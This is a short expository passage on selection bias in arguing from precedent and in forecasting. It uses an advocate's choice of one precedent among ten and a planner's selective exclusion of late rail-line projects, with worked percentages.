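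However, examining a precedent reveals nothing about the cases someone passed over to find it. The advocate's audience could confirm every likeness between her precedent and the present case without learning that she had nine others to choose from, eight of which probably turned out the other way. If she had stated a rule for which cases count, they could have looked for the other cases that fit it.

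A planner can also examine the members of a class one by one, but at two days for each line, 20 lines would take her forty working days, so she will probably study only a few. Which ones she studies matters, because she can find something unusual in almost any project. Suppose she wants a low forecast, studies only the 8 late lines and excludes 3 of them because of floods or bankruptcies. The share of late lines falls from 40 percent (8 of 20) to 29 percent (5 of 17). To be even-handed, she would have to look just as hard at the 12 punctual lines, some of which may have opened on time only because of a dry winter.
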